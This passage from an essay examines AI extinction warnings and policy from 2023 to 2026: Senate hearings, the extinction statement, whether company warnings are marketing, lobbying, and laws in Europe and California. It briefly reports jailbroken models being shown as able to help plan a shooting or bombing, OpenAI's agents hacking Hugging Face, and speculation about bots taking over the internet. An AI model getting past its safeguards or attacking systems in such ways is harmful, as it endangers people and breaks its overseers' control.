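He wanted the government to consider licensing and testing models above some threshold of capability, and he agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that an agency should issue the licences and be able to revoke them. He also proposed international standards, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. Marcus thought AGI might be 50 years off, but he still wanted a cabinet-level body and access for independent scientists to models before companies released them. Montgomery preferred rules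 for particular uses of AI and, when Graham pressed her on a new agency, said, "I don't think so." The law firm Pillsbury named four senators, from both parties, who supported the idea of an agency.

Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, couldn't recall representatives of large corporations ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. He and several colleagues repeatedly brought up social media, which they felt Congress had failed to regulate in time. Their work on social media had prepared them somewhat, but for a different problem, and it led to most of their questions. Marsha Blackburn had asked ChatGPT for a song in the style of Garth Brooks and wanted to know who would pay him. Amy Klobuchar had asked it for a tweet about queues at a Minnesota polling place, and the tweet sent voters to a made-up address. Akin Gump (2023), another law firm, summarized the senators'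 worries as intellectual property, disinformation, privacy, and economic and job security. Hawley's office titled its account *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (2023).

### Twenty-two words

Two weeks after the hearing, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that was clearly about extinction rather than jobs. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

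In introducing its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety gave two purposes. The first was to open up discussion, because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The second was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously, meaning that everybody would know it, know that everybody else knew it, and so on. Researchers had already admitted to some concern in surveys, but answering anonymously didn't tell them what their own colleagues thought. A public list of names could show them. A junior academic who signed below Hinton and Bengio was also less likely to look like a crank.

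Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, told reporters at the time that he had kept the statement to one sentence and left out remedies so that people who disagreed about the risks, or about what to do, could all sign. People could object to the pause letter's six-month period, its GPT-4 threshold or its proposed moratorium. The statement has no deadline, probability or account of how extinction would happen, so people who wanted a worldwide shutdown could sign it alongside people who were building AGI as fast as they could. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war also helped, because governments already spent money on preventing both and would not be taking on a new kind of duty.

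The disadvantage is that a minister could endorse the whole statement without changing any policy. Hendrycks went a little further in the Center for AI Safety's accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), asking for guardrails, new institutions and the same level of international effort that countries had made against nuclear war.

More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Center for AI Safety said it had confirmed each of them by email or personal contact. Of the 50 signatories shown on the statement's page, 21 have a professor's title and 20 work at AI companies or at large technology firms such as Google and Microsoft. David Silver, of Google DeepMind and University College London, is in both groups. Five are chief executives of AI companies: Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Mustafa Suleyman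 of Inflection AI and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. These 50 are presumably the best-known names, so the proportions may differ among the rest. Horvitz signed this statement too, as did Ted Lieu, a serving congressman. The press release noted that no leaders from Meta had signed.

Its headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", went slightly further than the statement. The signatories had agreed only that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside nuclear war, and a person could agree with that while thinking nuclear war was much more likely.

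The release named Hinton and Bengio before anyone from a company, but journalists didn't always keep that order. Goudarzi described the signatories as "industry professionals", named Altman and Hassabis ahead of Hinton, and asked why people with such fears kept releasing the technology. She also quoted Bender, who called the warning a distraction from the companies' conduct. CNN called the signatories "top industry leaders" and also named Altman and Hassabis. Many readers will have thought that the companies issued the warning, though a small nonprofit wrote it and professors made up a large part of the list.

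CNN's media newsletter complained that news organisations had treated the statement as one more headline among many, and that some major ones hadn't featured it on their homepages at all. This was one newsroom's impression, with no count to support it, but it suggests that the statement didn't get everyone's full attention.

### From the White House to Bletchley Park

The American government's first formal response was a set of voluntary commitments on managing AI's risks, which the Biden administration secured from companies in July. Blumenthal's subcommittee met again the following week. Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) counted this as the Judiciary Committee's fifth AI hearing of the year. The witnesses were Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, all of whom had signed the May statement on extinction risk (Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023) has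 the transcript).

Price (2023) points out in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the question of extinction had also reached Downing Street and the European Parliament by the time the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Lords committee of 2018 had wanted a global summit by the end of 2019. The summit came almost four years late, and by then heads of government were discussing the danger that the committee had set aside.

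A backlash had also started. The journal Nature published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already doing harm, and a week later the Washington Post ran an article that called the risk purely hypothetical. Price, a Cambridge philosopher, thought the editors had forgotten the basic safety rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, but its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. Commercial airlines have roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggested that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone. By that standard, sceptics could dismiss the danger only if they had good reason to be almost certain that the disaster would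 not happen.

The obvious objection is that this rule could prohibit almost anything, since anyone can imagine a remote catastrophe. Price answered that the probabilities people were giving for AI were far from tiny. They were, but his critics could fairly reply that these estimates are guesses, and his argument depends on their being at least somewhat reliable. His argument is stronger as a reason for governments to investigate than as a guide to what they should do afterwards.

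### How much coverage, and about what

Researchers who measured news coverage of AI in this period agree that it increased suddenly and sharply. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared coverage before and after November 2022 using frame semantics, a method that classifies sentences by the kind of situation their words bring to mind. The increase was so large that almost every subject connected with AI received more coverage, including in outlets that had hardly covered AI before. The tone became more cautious and even alarmist. The method can't establish that ChatGPT caused the change in tone, though ChatGPT seems the most likely cause of the increase in volume.

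*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) examined a large international collection of articles and found a more reserved tone in those about regulation and security. The number of articles varied considerably over time and between places, so no single country's newspapers can represent the world's.

Neither of those results separates extinction from other worries. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) comes closer, because human coders sorted Swedish articles by whether their core argument was about a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. Short-term risks included biased facial recognition in policing, and an article accusing AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity counted as long-term. All three kinds of article became more frequent from January 2023, but the increase was largest for short-term risks and modest for long-term ones. Most articles had no core argument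 about risk.

A Swedish newspaper reader in 2023 would have come across more arguments about AI's present harms than about human extinction. That doesn't match the memory of a time when everyone in AI only wanted to talk about extinction, but Sweden is a small country, and people who work on AI may well have talked of little else. When coverage of every AI topic rises at once, one topic can get far more attention than ever before and still be a small part of the total.

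Signatures on the pause letter give a rough idea of how long the excitement lasted. The Future of Life Institute's copy from 5 May 2023 had 27,565, and its website showed 31,810 in 2026, so about 87 per cent of those signatures came in the first six weeks. Some of the slowdown was inevitable, because there is little point in signing a request for a six-month pause once the six months are over. The disagreement behind the letter lasted longer. Anthis and colleagues collected 530,445 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and combined them with tweets and interviews. They identify three main debates about AI, and whether to slow it down or speed it up is a central part of one of them.

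### The product, the scientists and the companies

Without ChatGPT, there would probably have been no hearing in May, and newspapers would have given much less space to open letters. People could try ChatGPT themselves, and the senators who did got a fake speech and an imitation country song. It made AI seem urgent without making extinction easier to imagine, and it probably drew attention towards problems that users could see on a screen. This would help explain why arguments about short-term risks grew fastest in Sweden.

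In 2018 the Lords had sensibly trusted a computer scientist over a philosopher. When Hinton and Bengio spoke out, the worried side gained eminent computer scientists of its own, which it had never had before. They didn't need the companies' backing to make the news, since the pause letter and Hinton's resignation were both international stories before Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the May statement. It's hard to see how an earlier campaign could have recruited Hinton, since the systems of 2022 changed his mind.

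The heads of the companies mattered more to officials than to the press. Durbin was struck that businesses were asking for rules, and a request for licensing would have been harder to call alarmist when it came from a man who would need the licence. In 2016 the White House could cite private-sector experts who thought AGI was decades away, but an official who did the same in June 2023 would have had to explain why the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had just ranked the danger with nuclear war.

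## Are warnings believed when AI companies give them?

The chief executives' signatures impressed officials in 2023, but they also made it easy for critics to call the warning marketing. The Los Angeles Times' news report on the extinction statement, *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), quoted the paper's columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued in March that for someone in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves ...".

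A warning is most convincing when it hurts the person who gives it. If the head of a cigarette company had announced in 1955 that smoking caused cancer, nobody would have suspected him of doing it to increase sales. An AI executive's warning that his product might kill everyone is less convincing if it also helps him by making the product sound powerful, attracting investors or leading to rules that his rivals can't afford to follow.

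Suppose a senator thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI is seriously dangerous. She expects an executive to warn her with 80 per cent probability if it is, and with 20 per cent probability if it isn't. If he warns her, she should raise her estimate to about 17 per cent. If she instead thinks warnings are good for business, and that he would give one 60 per cent of the time even if AI were safe, she should raise it only to about 7 per cent. If he would be equally likely to warn her either way, her estimate should stay at 5 per cent.

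### The marketing critique

The best-known early attack was aimed at the pause letter, not at company heads. The Distributed AI Research Institute published this reply, DAIR (2023), on 31 March 2023, and its authors included Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as labelling synthetic media, but objected to its "fearmongering and AI hype". They argued that talk of powerful digital minds encourages people to trust chatbots too much and blames machines for what their builders do. They didn't accuse companies of warning people in order to sell anything, which would have been an odd complaint about that letter because, as the Los Angeles Times pointed out, no executive of a major AI company had backed it.

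Later that year, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna accused corporate laboratories of "posturing" that draws regulators towards imaginary scenarios, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They wanted regulators to look at wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination instead. Dylan Baker, a colleague of Hanna's at DAIR, called the extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

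In a 2023 article in Undark, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, explained how AI companies might benefit from warning about extinction. He suggested that discussing a hypothetical catastrophe costs a company much less than fixing biased software or reducing its energy use. He also thought that "doomsaying is great marketing", because a business that hears AI could end the world will worry about being left without it. Governments might react the same way and decide they can't let China get there first. His argument doesn't require anyone to be lying. He knew many of the signatories, considered some of them friends, and thought most were genuinely afraid.

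Others suspected that the companies wanted to influence regulation. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz compared their requests for rules to those of Facebook, which had asked for regulation and then had a say when legislators wrote it. In Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), the journalist Natasha Lomas observed that the extinction statement did not call for a pause, which could have threatened OpenAI's lead.

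The most ambitious version came three years later, in Kayser-Bril (2026), *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. It starts with the tobacco strategy that Baum had feared AI companies would copy. Kayser-Bril thinks the companies did something new by exaggerating a future danger so that politicians would neglect existing ones. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States, and within months she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

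Kayser-Bril has no document showing that anyone planned this, and he thinks a secret meeting is unlikely. Some of his history is wrong. He says American government documents from 2016 never listed the collapse of society among AI's risks, but a White House report from October of that year mentioned human extinction. He also says the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the extinction statement, but they only signed it.

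The critique can be tested. If companies warn people mainly to sell AI, the warnings should have begun when the companies had something to sell, and people with no financial stake in AI should be much less worried. If the warnings are meant to distract from present harms, audiences who hear about extinction should lose interest in the harms. If companies want rules that hamper their rivals, they should support such rules when a legislature proposes them.

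### Testing it

The first prediction fails badly. Scott Alexander defends the companies' sincerity in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Astral Codex Ten, October 2026). He reproduces part of a 62-page strategy debate from October 2013, in which Dario Amodei, Yudkowsky and others discussed the risk that a superintelligence would destroy humanity. Amodei didn't work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped the organisations building AI could be made to cooperate on safety. The sentence that Blumenthal read back to Altman in the Senate comes from a February 2015 post, written ten months before OpenAI was founded. Musk's 2014 warnings also came before he had any AI business.

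Warnings that came years before the decision to make a product were probably not advertisements for it. The suspicion about regulation is more plausible. In the same 2015 post, Altman wrote that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and before the end of that year he was running a laboratory that he presumably counted among the good guys.

Amodei already expected serious danger in 2013, so he would probably be warning people in 2026 whatever his company's models had done in the meantime. His record is good evidence that he means his warnings, but it makes them less informative about what has changed. Hinton's warnings are more informative about that, because the new systems changed his mind.

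People without a stake in the companies are worried too. Alexander cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. By his account, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He also cites Bengio and Hinton, and says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. That is true of Bengio, but Hinton had worked at Google until just before he spoke out. Nor does a financial interest in AI lead everyone to warn of extinction. Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's most prestigious prize with Bengio and Hinton, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

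Gebru, Bender and their co-authors replied to this kind of evidence by describing academics enjoying the AI boom as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". Many do receive company money, so the objection deserves an answer in individual cases. But applied as a general rule, it would disqualify nearly everyone with relevant expertise, including most of the AI researchers who think the danger is exaggerated.

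Some employees have put their own money at risk to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though he stood to lose about $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions. It's hard to call that marketing. But while these decisions show that Kokotajlo and Coxon were sincere, they are weaker evidence about the executives who stayed, especially since both men accused their former employers of recklessness.

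In a study published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich directly tested whether apocalyptic warnings distract people from AI's present problems. According to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities, they ran three online experiments in which more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain saw different accounts of AI's risks. People who read apocalyptic warnings remained just as ready to worry about present problems. This seriously weakens the claim that the public can't think about both. Calo's point that money and official attention are finite is harder to test this way, because survey respondents don't have to choose which bills to debate. Swoboda and colleagues' evidence that politicians kept legislating on other AI problems is more relevant to that point, and it doesn't support the critics either.

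The evidence on regulation is mixed. Companies asked for licensing in 2023 and have since opposed several binding bills. Their opposition makes it less likely that they wanted regulation in order to burden smaller rivals, but it fits a more modest suspicion, that executives are happy to warn of extinction as long as they don't have to give anything up. Nobody who signed the pause letter is known to have stopped work because of it, and soon afterwards reporters learned that Musk was backing a competitor to ChatGPT. Musk had asked for a pause when he was behind Altman, who signed a one-sentence warning that did not call for one.

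Companies don't seem to mention extinction in their ordinary advertising. The media scholar Michael Serazio studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, with examples such as AI organising a book club and writing a child's fan letter (*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, 2026). He still thinks the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not", because investors who have put in hundreds of billions of dollars want to hear that the technology is immensely powerful. He says a warning can be both alarmist and advertising. That seems right, but if sincere warnings can also help sales, then the fact that they help sales is little reason to think they are false.

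### Which messengers do people trust?

The obvious way to test whether the speaker matters is to give two groups the same warning about extinction, telling one that it came from an AI company's chief executive and the other that it came from an independent scientist. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. *Paper Summary*, an account of research on American and Dutch audiences, describes a study that used a video of Musk, a CNN item about Hawking and several articles. Those items differ in content as well as speaker, so comparing them can't show how much the speaker mattered.

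Pollsters have asked people whom they trust with AI, which is a different question from whether they believe AI companies' warnings. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported an August 2023 YouGov poll for an AI policy think tank, in which 82 per cent of American voters said they didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reported a survey of more than 1,500 American adults on who should make decisions about AI. In it, 54 per cent trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some", while 13 per cent trusted AI chief executives "a lot" and 34 per cent "not at all". The 54 and 13 per cent figures aren't comparable, because the first includes people with only some trust. Americans who use AI several times a day trust the executives more than other Americans do, and more than they trust Congress.

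Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27 per cent of Americans at least somewhat trust businesses in general to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025 but still higher than in 2023 and 2024. Among people aged 18 to 29, the share fell from 30 to 20 per cent, and 41 per cent of that group had no trust at all.

These figures don't show that people disbelieve company warnings, because distrust of a company's conduct can make a warning about its products more believable. Someone who thinks Altman would cut corners, for example, has more reason to worry when he says his product is dangerous. The same distrust wouldn't help a company promising that everything was safe.

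The best evidence on how lawmakers respond comes from García Martínez, who was trying to persuade them. She found that if she simply told British parliamentarians that AI posed an extinction risk, she could expect them to ask how, and as a young policy adviser, she lacked the authority to answer convincingly. So she showed them the 2023 statement and its signatories instead, explaining who Hinton and Bengio were and pointing out Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. As they scanned the page, some remarked, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." Some were surprised, or even uncomfortable, that the people building the technology had signed.

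Others told her that the chief executives were hyping AI to attract investment. She considers this a fair concern and answers it by pointing back to the scientists and to employees who gave up shares to speak. The executives' names seem to get politicians' attention, but she didn't show some lawmakers a list without executives for comparison, so it's impossible to say how much those names added.

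She also reports that several of the people she met, especially MPs and their staff, were often lobbied by technology firms about AI's benefits and found it refreshing to hear someone else talk about the risks. If talking about extinction were an effective way to sell AI, one would expect the firms' lobbyists to do it.

### Altman changes his tone

Not all executives kept repeating the 2023 warning. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies partly on how openly they discuss extreme risks, has compiled their leaders' statements. In early 2023 Altman said the bad case was "lights out for all of us", and that May he asked the Senate for federal licensing. In 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. He also wrote that year that living through the singularity would feel "impressive but manageable", partly because society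 adapts quickly.

OpenAI still discussed the danger in November 2025, when it said it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and raised the possibility that the whole field might slow down to study them as AI came closer to improving itself. The Future of Life Institute doesn't record a similar softening at Anthropic, which it credits with warning about extreme risks regularly and without prompting. Amodei called the Paris AI summit of February 2025 a missed opportunity. But his October 2025 statement on American leadership in AI promised "human progress, not peril", a phrase more politically acceptable in Washington than his remarks about millions of deaths.

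A company's public statements could also be quite different from its leader's. Hassabis regularly discussed extreme risks in interviews, but Google DeepMind's corporate communications rarely did, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the Paris summit that the biggest risk could be missing out. At Meta, LeCun called the existential threat "complete B.S." Google and Meta were competing with OpenAI and Anthropic for customers and engineers, so they apparently didn't think they needed to predict disaster to attract either group.

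Altman's change is the best evidence for the critics' suspicions about regulation, since he became more relaxed about the danger as he became less keen on government approval. It fits the sales theory less well, because OpenAI needed far more money in 2025 than when he was talking about "lights out", so if fear attracted investors, he had more reason to use it then. He may also have become less worried, or have decided that Washington no longer wanted to hear warnings, but we can't tell which from his public statements.

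### The alarms of late 2026

The warnings resumed prominently in September 2026, when Coxon wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. On 12 September Amodei published an essay of nearly 4,000 words called "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Is there any truth to the AI doom talk?* (Hardy, 2026) quotes its central sentence: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

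Amodei's request went further than the 2023 statement, which only asked people to treat extinction risk as a priority. Anthropic would lose something by slowing down, which makes the request more credible than a warning alone. How much more credible depends on whether its rivals would slow down too, because a company that gets all its rivals to slow down at the same time may keep the lead it would give up by slowing down alone.

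Some critics examined Amodei's claims rather than his motives. Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Эксперты оценили способность ИИ действительно уничтожить человечество* (2026) summarises an article in which the Guardian put six statements about AI to experts. One was Amodei's suggestion that a swarm of bots might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, thought people should neither dismiss Amodei's fears nor take them at face value. He found the suggestion about bots absurd because so much of the internet runs on infrastructure belonging to Cloudflare, Google and Amazon, which he doubted anyone could disable for long without a state's help. Niels Rogge, an engineer at Hugging Face, also called it nonsense, and his opinion is useful because OpenAI's agents had recently hacked his company.

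Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that nobody can confirm or refute Hubinger's percentage. She is right that it isn't a measurement. But she can't measure the opposite claim either, and a government still has to decide what to do.

Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complained that journalists had asked remarkably little about where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and had assumed that the people who make AI must know best. On the BBC's Newsnight, Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Bender objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", in which journalists defer to people in the industry and treat its critics as the designated sceptics. Alexander was annoyed by almost the opposite, the many commentators who called the warnings a plot to raise share prices.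 Both reactions were evidently common. Serazio pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering selling shares to the public, at valuations that could reach a trillion dollars.

Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* describes a different problem for the companies. Their founders told people for years that AI might replace them or worse, then seemed baffled when people believed them. If the warnings were meant as advertising, much of the audience didn't take them that way.

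By November some warnings were even more extreme. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, and Alexander lists him among the people who gave up company jobs to work on the danger. He now sits on OpenAI's board, though he was speaking for himself. Most people who share his fears thought such a disaster was more likely years away.

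The main new evidence came from METR, which takes no money from AI companies. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because the models were helping to build their successors. But Anthropic redacted the most important data, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish said competitors could have used to speed up their own research. He may well be right, but outsiders had to take the conclusion largely on trust, and METR had disclosed in May that some of its researchers have close friends, relatives or other strong social ties at AI companies.

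OpenAI published richer data within days of METR's report and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar measure. A company trying to frighten investors into buying its shares would be unlikely to publish that result. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed people in the field, said the debate most urgently needed far more concrete evidence, of better quality.

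## Did the companies' access to officials shape the rules?

Officials who distrust AI executives' public statements may still depend on the executives' staff in private, because outsiders know little about unreleased models. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each gave House Homeland Security Committee staff a classified briefing on new models with hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, was also holding private roundtables with technology executives. He said such contact helped ensure that "Congress is asking the right questions".

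Companies supply expertise that legislators lack, so they help decide what legislators worry about, even if they mislead nobody. A committee that learns about AI from briefings on hacking will probably hold its hearings on hacking. But expertise can also alarm people. At another briefing, committee members saw how someone could use "jailbroken" models, whose safeguards a user has disabled, to carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Afterward, August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, wanted guardrails and wanted Congress to work with "our industry partners" to keep children safe.

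Companies can also fund the research that officials read, which is partly why Gebru, Bender and their co-authors worried about academics' dependence on Silicon Valley. Companies or their executives can pay for election campaigns too. Lobbying and donations are fairly well documented, but it's much harder to tell whether any of this changed a law. The best available method is to compare what companies asked for with what they got.

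### Counting the lobbyists

American lobbyists must disclose the subjects they work on. The campaign group Public Citizen searched these disclosures for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles and data centres. Its *Generative Influence* reports that the number of lobbyists working on these subjects was flat from 2020 to 2022, rose sharply in 2023 and has grown since. By 2025 it had reached 3,570, or 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* puts the growth over three years at nearly 170 per cent, which implies about 1,300 lobbyists in 2022.

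These figures overstate the number of people who work on AI full-time, because a lobbyist who mentioned it once in a year counts as much as one who worked on nothing else. Argyll, in *Fergus Argyll's Shortform*, found a newspaper's figure of 11 per cent for 2023 hard to believe and noted that the search terms were broad. Public Citizen partly answers this objection by reporting that 90 per cent of the 2025 lobbyists had mentioned AI itself, but some of the growth must still come from people using a fashionable term for work they already did.

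Most of these lobbyists don't work for AI companies either. Software and services firms account for 30 per cent of them. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reports that the organisations lobbying on AI in the third quarter of 2023 included the Recording Industry Association of America, AARP (which was worried about age discrimination in hiring) and Major League Baseball. Some of these lobbying groups have interests that conflict with OpenAI's, such as record labels that want to stop chatbots from copying their songs.

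The spending of the AI companies themselves is easier to interpret. Anthropic registered to lobby for the first time in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year. OpenAI also started in 2023 and spent $380,000 over the whole year, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Those figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), which also reports $2.15 million for the chip maker Nvidia. (The three add up to $5.79 million. The $7.5 million in the headline is a watchdog's total, and the gap comes from differences in how the companies account for lobbying.)

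Older technology companies had been lobbying in Washington much longer. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), Microsoft has spent at least $2 million a quarter since 2021, and Google regularly spends more than $3 million. But those totals cover all of the companies' lobbying, including on privacy, tax and competition.

The most useful record for the lateness claim is an OpenSecrets analysis of lobbying disclosures going back to the 2000s, which appears in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying, AI Is Now a Major Area of Focus*. AI barely featured until the late 2010s, when the number of organisations lobbying on it passed 100, partly because companies had begun to call their existing analytics and automation AI. The number tripled in 2023 and reached 774 by 2025. So in Washington, at least, most lobbying on AI began in 2023,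 the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement, although the large companies already knew which officials to contact.

### Who got the meetings

Campaigners often say that industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society did. The ratio comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels watchdog, which counted 97 meetings on AI with senior Commission officials in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry (including ten with Google), 12 with civil society and one with academics.

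The imbalance is real, but the count covers a single year. The Commission published its draft of the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and by 2023 the European Parliament and the member states were negotiating over the text. The count can't show who influenced the original draft, what anyone asked for, or how many meeting requests officials turned down. A few dozen companies with Brussels offices will also naturally request more meetings than a handful of charities.

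The US Senate was more deliberate about inviting a mix of guests. Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums. Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and the heads of Google and Microsoft came to the first, alongside union and civil rights leaders. MIRI's chief executive attended a later forum on doomsday scenarios. So people who feared extinction reached these senators in the same autumn as the companies did, though with much less publicity.

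In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and development, and left most questions of regulation to the Senate's committees. This fits the view of Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry who advised the Federal Trade Commission under Biden. She thinks the companies' lobbying has been as much about winning government support as about deterring regulation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). But many senators wanted to spend money on AI regardless of the lobbying, mainly because of China.

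### Europe and California

In September 2022, OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. Legislators were considering whether the AI Act should treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, which would have imposed strict requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. *TIME* published OpenAI's paper in June 2023. A few weeks earlier, Altman had said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, then said it had no plans to leave.

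The final EU law, adopted in 2024, doesn't treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, which is what OpenAI had asked for. But it gives their developers a separate set of duties that the Commission's 2021 draft didn't include. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act identifies mainly by the amount of computation used in training, must assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. OpenAI still ended up with more obligations than the 2021 draft would have given it, probably because lawmakers could no longer ignore general-purpose models after ChatGPT.

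Companies came closer to stopping a law altogether in California. In 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill about models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

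The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener that Anthropic endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down.

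This is probably the best example of companies getting a frontier AI law weakened. But Newsom had also heard objections from Democratic members of Congress and university researchers, and any governor of California has reasons to look after the technology industry whether or not it lobbies. Anthropic's part in it also makes it hard to treat "the industry" as a single lobby.

### The attempt to override the states

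OpenAI says only the federal government should regulate AI, while Anthropic has supported state laws in New York and California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Federal pre-emption, in which Congress bars states from regulating AI, would avoid the nuisance of fifty different sets of rules. But if Congress does this without passing strong rules itself, the companies will have hardly any rules to follow.

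The industry has repeatedly sought federal pre-emption of state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Trump then signed an executive order against state regulation. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress in a published framework to override state laws, and Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to the Leading the Future network, urged Congress to adopt the framework, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s Dark Money*. The same month, lobbyists who had spent more than a year lobbying the White House turned to Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going—Congress* (2026).

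Kak told the Financial Times that by July the industry had clearly lost that fight in Congress. But she said very little else had changed on regulation, and called it a good quarter for the companies. In her view, the lobbying led the government to issue mild signals instead of enforceable rules.

She may be right, but inaction in Congress is very hard to interpret because most bills fail. For years, Congress had failed to pass social media rules that members of both parties said they wanted. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the 2026 election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". That requirement protects companies from strict federal rules, but also makes it harder for them to get a federal law overriding state laws.

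Nvidia had a clearer success. Infobae reports that its lobbying spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to about $6 million in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* reports that lawmakers dropped limits on chip exports from the defence bill for fiscal 2026, and that Nvidia won the Trump administration's approval to sell AI chips to China. Critics in both parties had wanted the limits, as had many people worried about AI safety, some of whom had spent years in low-profile policy jobs working for such restrictions.

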